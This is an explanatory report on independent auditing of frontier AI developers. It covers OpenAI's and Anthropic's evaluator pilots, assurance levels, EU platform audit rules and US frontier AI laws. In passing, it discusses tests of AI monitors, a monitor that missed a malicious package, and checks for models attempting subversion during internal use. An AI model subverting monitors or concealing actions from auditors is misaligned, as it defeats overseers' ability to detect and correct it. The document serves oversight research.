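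Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule isn't unreasonable in itself, since an auditor would want more than one person's word. But if only one engineer has noticed a problem, there may be no other evidence of it, and then OpenAI decides whether Apollo can report it. Apollo can still say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

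If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule could easily deter someone who wants to raise a concern without telling a manager.

Transluce's pilot is shorter, at six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". That redaction right is much broader than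 the open letter would allow, since nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise from internal use. If so, the public won't hear what Transluce finds about them. OpenAI's managers can't suppress those findings entirely, because Transluce will give the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can raise disputes with it directly.

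METR has more freedom within a narrow assignment. It can set its own priorities for the run it is examining, including searching for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Choosing the largest run is sensible because OpenAI then can't as easily offer a well-behaved example, but the results won't cover other runs. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle to another test of OpenAI's monitors.

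Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but outsiders shouldn't treat it as independent assurance.

### Was this employee-like access?

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Such conversations, she said, "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

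OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

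This reply explains why OpenAI started small, but it doesn't address the complaint that Altman promised something else. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, which OpenAI ran voluntarily, but says they don't meet Altman's commitment.

A review's narrow scope matters less if its conclusions are equally narrow. Transluce doesn't need to see Slack to reach a useful conclusion about the evaluations it reads. Apollo's third claim, that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use, is much harder to support with selected records. An auditor would need to know that the list of incidents was complete, and employees' messages are one of the few places where an unrecorded incident might turn up.

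OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time for the company to fix problems before publication. The delay protects the public if the problem is a weakness that attackers could use, but there is less reason for it if the finding is that the company ignored its own policy.

### Anthropic's terms

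Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company equipment and desks at Anthropic, and their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic had pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators when it signed a White House accord.

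Anthropic's announced terms allow broader access than OpenAI has given any of its four assessors. The November assessment was only a partial test of those terms, because METR had already worked for nine weeks when Anthropic announced them and finished two weeks later.

Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings, which is a change from the terms of the October review. It can require redactions within categories of sensitive information that it set in advance, but it also decides what belongs in those categories. METR describes the redaction right in the November reviews more broadly, as covering any non-public information. Under either description, Anthropic decides what to redact from a review of itself. METR can announce that redactions affected a conclusion, which gives it some leverage, but readers still can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from the missing evidence.

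On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference that reviewers also need the right expertise and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Reproducing a test may require a model's weights. An evaluator who tests only the model can also miss the effect of the surrounding software, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

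Anthropic has compared its arrangement with that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But those examiners represent public authorities with legal powers, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes a finding, whereas an AI company that invites evaluators voluntarily can decline to renew the invitation. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

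## What an audit report can claim and what laws require of it

In October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models posed a low risk. Most readers couldn't see the evidence, so they had to decide how much weight to put on a "best guess". Accountants use standard wording so readers can tell both what the auditor concluded and how thoroughly the auditor looked.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

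An auditor who gives reasonable assurance has enough evidence to state a conclusion directly, such as "The company complied with the rule." *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets rules for audits of large online platforms, defines this level as "high but not absolute". Brundage and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear power use the same concept.

For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, often mainly interviewing people and comparing figures, and words the conclusion negatively: "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the company broke the rule." An auditor who had looked at very little could truthfully write that, so readers also need to know what work the auditor did. Neither limited nor reasonable assurance corresponds to a fixed probability.

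METR's October review would count as limited assurance at most, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its own risk report.

### Four outcomes of a financial audit

A financial audit can end in four ways. The examples apply each one to the earlier claim that the hiring tool uses wrong employment dates for fewer than 1% of applicants.

| Outcome | When the auditor gives it | Example |
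|---|---|---|
| Unqualified opinion | The claim holds in every respect that matters | Fewer than 1% of applicants had wrong dates |
| Qualified opinion | The claim holds except for a serious but contained fault or gap in the evidence | The claim held except for scanned CVs, 6% of which had wrong dates |
| Adverse opinion | The fault is serious and widespread | The tool used wrong dates for 12% of applicants, across all kinds of job |
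| Disclaimer of opinion | The auditor couldn't get enough evidence, and the gap could hide serious and widespread faults | The developer didn't supply the original CVs |

A qualified opinion is one with a reservation, so an unqualified opinion is the best result. A disclaimer gives no assurance, though it may sound milder than an adverse opinion.

When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw "adverse inferences", and they cite the accounting standards on modified opinions. Under those standards, though, a refusal normally leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, because an auditor who hasn't seen the records has no proof of a fault. The auditor can reasonably suspect that the missing records are unflattering, but should report the refusal, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI, rather than an unproven fault.

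### Three conclusions about the hiring tool

Suppose three auditors examine the same hiring tool, and each writes an accurate conclusion.

| Audit | Sample conclusion | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | "Among 700 applicants scored by version 4.2 from January to June, the tool selected women at 73% of the rate for men (95% interval: 57% to 95%). We cannot conclude whether it meets the 80% requirement in general." | Why the rates differ, whether they differ by job or race, and whether recruiters follow the scores |
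| Process | "The developer followed its policy for version 4.2. It recorded its reasons for choosing the training target, tested selection rates before release and obtained the named manager's approval." | What the tests found, whether the target was a good choice, and whether the policy is adequate |
| Controls | "From January to June, staff answered applicants' complaints within ten working days, as the procedure requires. A random sample of 59 contained no exceptions, which supports a lapse rate of at most 5%." | Whether the answers were right, and how the tool treated people who never complained |

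A salesperson who quoted only the second and third conclusions would be telling the truth, but could easily leave a customer thinking that the tool treats women fairly. In the first conclusion, the auditor reports a finding but gives no opinion on the 80% requirement, because the sample is too small.

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state its scope, its level of assurance, its conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning behind them. The scope would list what the auditor excluded and why, for instance because time ran out or the company denied access. They accept that the public may get only a summary or a redacted version, while the board receives the whole report.

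### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two levels of assurance may be too few when an audit of a company could take anywhere from three weeks to several years. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. Auditors at each level also get the access listed for the lower levels.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
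| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with reasoning traces and output probabilities; filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities, some attacks on the safeguards, document review and interviews | Yes, after early pilots |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training data and logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, checking that customers get the audited model, and comparing practice with policy | Not quite; expected by mid-2026 with more investment |
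| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything inside every model; all training data; any process or decision; all relevant staff | Continuous monitoring of models and computing use, and review of major decisions as managers make them | No; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; full access for several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Checks on the hardware, including taking samples apart, and rewards for whistleblowers | No; possibly late 2027 |

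The dates for the top two levels depended on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They designed AAL-4 partly for arms control, since the United States and China might one day need to verify each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

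An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might conclude that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that staff followed the release procedure for one model. Neither conclusion covers the whole company.

### Why mistakes are easier to find than deception

At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they collect direct evidence but still assume that the areas they sample are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. That assumption does little harm if the company is merely careless.

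Suppose a company did 200 training runs last year and skipped a required safety check in ten of them. If its staff give the auditor a complete list, and the auditor examines 30 runs at random, the sample has about an 81% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the staff leave those ten off the list, the chance is zero, and even an auditor who examined all 190 remaining runs would find that the check was done in every one.

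To find the missing runs, the auditor needs a record that the people hiding them don't control. At AAL-3, the auditor compares the computing power the company's chips supplied with the amount the listed runs used, and asks about any large difference. This comparison works only if nobody has tampered with the measurements, so at AAL-4 the auditor also checks the hardware and the logging software. The auditor could still miss an entirely new method of evasion. Brundage and colleagues also want someone other than the audited company to pay for AAL-3 audits.

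The levels help readers avoid reading too much into a short test, but each level combines duration, access and scope, which can vary separately. An auditor could spend two years with full access to one filter, become very confident that it works, and learn nothing about the rest of the company. The outside reviews of 2026 are also hard to place on the scale. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic resembled AAL-2, but METR was studying one narrow question. Transluce will have some AAL-2 access at OpenAI, but only for six weeks. Readers would learn more from a report that gave all three alongside the level.

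The name of the lowest level could also mislead. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not consider an AAL-1 engagement thorough enough to be an audit.

### When a conclusion expires

An audit report needs to state the dates its evidence covers and the conditions under which readers should stop relying on it. A claim such as "The tool selects women at an acceptable rate" can become false next week, whereas "The tool selected 22% of women between January and June" will always be true if it is true now.

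Those conditions have to include the configuration. Suppose 30% of men and 30% of women score above the hiring tool's cut-off of 60. If the employer raises the cut-off to 80, perhaps 4% of men and 2% of women will pass. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's would then fall from 1 to 0.5, although the model is the same. A useful conclusion would specify the model version, the cut-off, the program that reads the CVs and the jobs covered.

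It is harder to decide how large a change should invalidate an audit's conclusion. If every update does, a tool that changes weekly will almost never have a valid audit, but if only "major" updates count, the developer will be tempted to call its updates minor. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI auditing has no agreed equivalent of the thresholds that financial auditors use to decide which errors matter.

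One option is to rerun a fixed set of old applications after each update. Suppose the tool originally selected 300 of 1,000 men and 220 of 1,000 women in the set. A rule that cancels the conclusion when more than 1% of decisions change would allow 20 changes. If all 20 were rejections of women the tool had previously selected, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's would drop from 0.73 to 0.67 without triggering the rule. The auditor should therefore set the limit on the ratio, because the conclusion is about the ratio.

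Other industries already use versions of this arrangement. In aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to warn their auditors about planned changes, and they advise auditors not to overreact to small ones. A time limit is simpler, and it protects readers from changes that nobody thought to list. Desai describes a new joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC, in which auditors examine a company's controls and testers retest its AI agents every quarter.

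### How Europe audits online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act contains one of the most detailed legal regimes for auditing algorithms. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The platform chooses the auditor but can't choose a firm that has recently advised it on the matters under audit. The European Commission counts as such advice even a one-off test of content moderation for the platform's internal use.

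For each legal duty, the auditor must reach reasonable assurance, which the European Commission describes as the highest level of rigour and depth. This is demanding because the regulation defines "misstatement" to include deliberate omissions as well as honest errors. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale on which auditors can't expect to catch most deliberate concealment below AAL-3. However, the platform must give its auditors access to data, computer systems, staff and premises without undue delay, and must not interfere with their choice of methods.

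For example, before an audit of the duty to protect minors begins, the platform describes its controls, such as age checks, and hands over its measurements and the benchmarks it uses to judge them. The auditor then estimates the audit risk. A video platform popular with teenagers would have a high inherent risk. The auditor examines whether the age checks work, how the platform monitors them, and whether it can detect adults who use the service to harm children.

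The regulation uses the accountants' terms inherent risk, control risk and detection risk, but its definitions fit together less neatly. Inherent risk is the risk that the platform breaks the law. Control risk is the risk that the platform's controls fail to catch a misstatement in the information it gives the auditor, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses such a misstatement. A platform can break the law and report the breach accurately, so a breach need not involve a misstatement. Auditors therefore can't multiply the three risks to get the chance of missing a breach. The regulation instead requires a reasoned analysis for each duty, which the auditor updates as evidence comes in.

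Auditors must always test the platform's controls and analyse information about compliance, such as logs and decision rules. They must test compliance itself, including through experiments on the algorithms, only if they have reasonable doubts or consider the tests necessary. The regulation's introductory recitals go further and recommend that audits of algorithms include tests, for instance in a simulated environment or by attacking the live system. For chatbots and other features built on language models, auditors should assess the controls first and then choose tests based on how strong those controls are.

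A misstatement can also be an error in the test environment that the platform supplies. That definition would cover the faulty configuration of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI gave AISI.

The auditor can reach three conclusions about each duty. "Positive" means that the platform complied and "negative" that it didn't. "Positive with comments" means that it complied but the auditor recommends improvements or comments on the platform's benchmarks. This differs from an accountant's qualified opinion, because the comments can't concern a failure to comply. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion must explain why, much as an accountant does in a disclaimer of opinion.

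A negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion on the platform's legal duties negative, so a platform that met 39 of 40 duties gets the same overall opinion as one that met none. The chance of a mistaken negative opinion also grows with the number of duties. If a platform met all 40, and the auditor had an independent 2% chance of wrongly finding a breach of each, the chance of a negative opinion would be 55%. Comparing platforms therefore requires looking at the separate conclusions.

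A positive conclusion may show only that a platform met an easy target, because auditors base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. If a platform meets its target for removing illegal posts, for example, an auditor who thinks the target is too easy may still have to write "positive with comments". The rules limit this problem for the most serious risks by requiring the auditor to judge whether the platform's safeguards are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

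Each audit covers the period starting when the previous one ended, so there are no gaps. Auditors must record a breach even if it lasted for only part of the period. The platform publishes the report three months after the audit ends, and regulators can use the results in their supervision, according to EUR-Lex. The Commission treats audits as one of several sources of information, which is sensible because much of an audit depends on the platform's own benchmarks.

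### What American rules ask auditors to examine

The American rules for frontier AI are newer and much less specific. New York City's law on hiring tools specifies which ratios auditors must calculate, but lawmakers writing rules for frontier models have mostly let companies choose their own safety practices and then asked someone to check them.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What an outside auditor examines | Model tests, processes or controls? |
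|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | The law requires no outside audit | Leaves the choice to companies, with checks by government |
| New York's frontier AI law | Law | The law requires no outside audit | Follows a similar approach to California's |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | Law, with audits from 2028 | Probably the practices that the company has chosen | Probably processes and controls, with tests where the company promised them |
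| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Federal bill | Whether the company follows its own safety framework | Depends on the framework |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers | Federal bill | Whether the framework is adequate against catastrophic risks | Leaves the methods to the verifiers |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitment by six companies | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Controls |

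*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California's SB 53, passed in 2025, leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims. The law also inspired the New York and Illinois frameworks, though only Illinois made outside auditors compulsory. *Trust but Verify* argues that California's approach produces evidence for later laws without prescribing methods too early. The drawback is that verification requires skilled government staff, who are scarce.

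The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in full the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, would go further. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23 and that the House referred it to two committees the same day. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit of whether they follow it. Licensed "independent verification organizations" would also assess whether the very largest developers' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation.

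Together, these two examinations would support a conclusion about a company's actual safety, though only for developers large enough to need both. Neither is sufficient alone. According to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, the verifier judges whether the framework is adequate "when followed properly", so it could approve an excellent framework that staff ignore. An annual auditor would catch that failure, but could also confirm that staff are faithfully following a useless framework.

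The bill doesn't prescribe a testing method. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, praises this because competing verifiers could improve their methods over time. King also welcomes the flexibility. But verifiers could also compete for clients by being lenient, so a lot depends on whether the government withdraws the licences of those that are. An earlier draft was more specific about what assessments should cover and when. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes assessments every six months, covering a developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and response to detected risks.

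OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its compulsory audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessments.

### The White House accord

Six companies have voluntarily promised to hire auditors. On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed an accord with four layers of oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

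The outside auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026). Taken literally, this covers whether controls work as designed, but not whether the design is adequate. An auditor following that wording could have passed the Anthropic monitor that would have missed the malicious software package while working as designed.

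The wording doesn't require the auditor to test a model either. The companies' own controls are supposed to monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, so an auditor would at least have to check that someone ran those tests. A careful auditor would also repeat some of them and examine the controls' design, but an auditor could fulfil the commitment with much less work. Desai similarly complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

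The companies have since agreed on dates, which the White House published on December 3. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
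| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadlines also allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards against which the auditor would judge its controls. The auditor could use that month to learn how the company works, but if it helps write the standards, it will later be judging its own advice.
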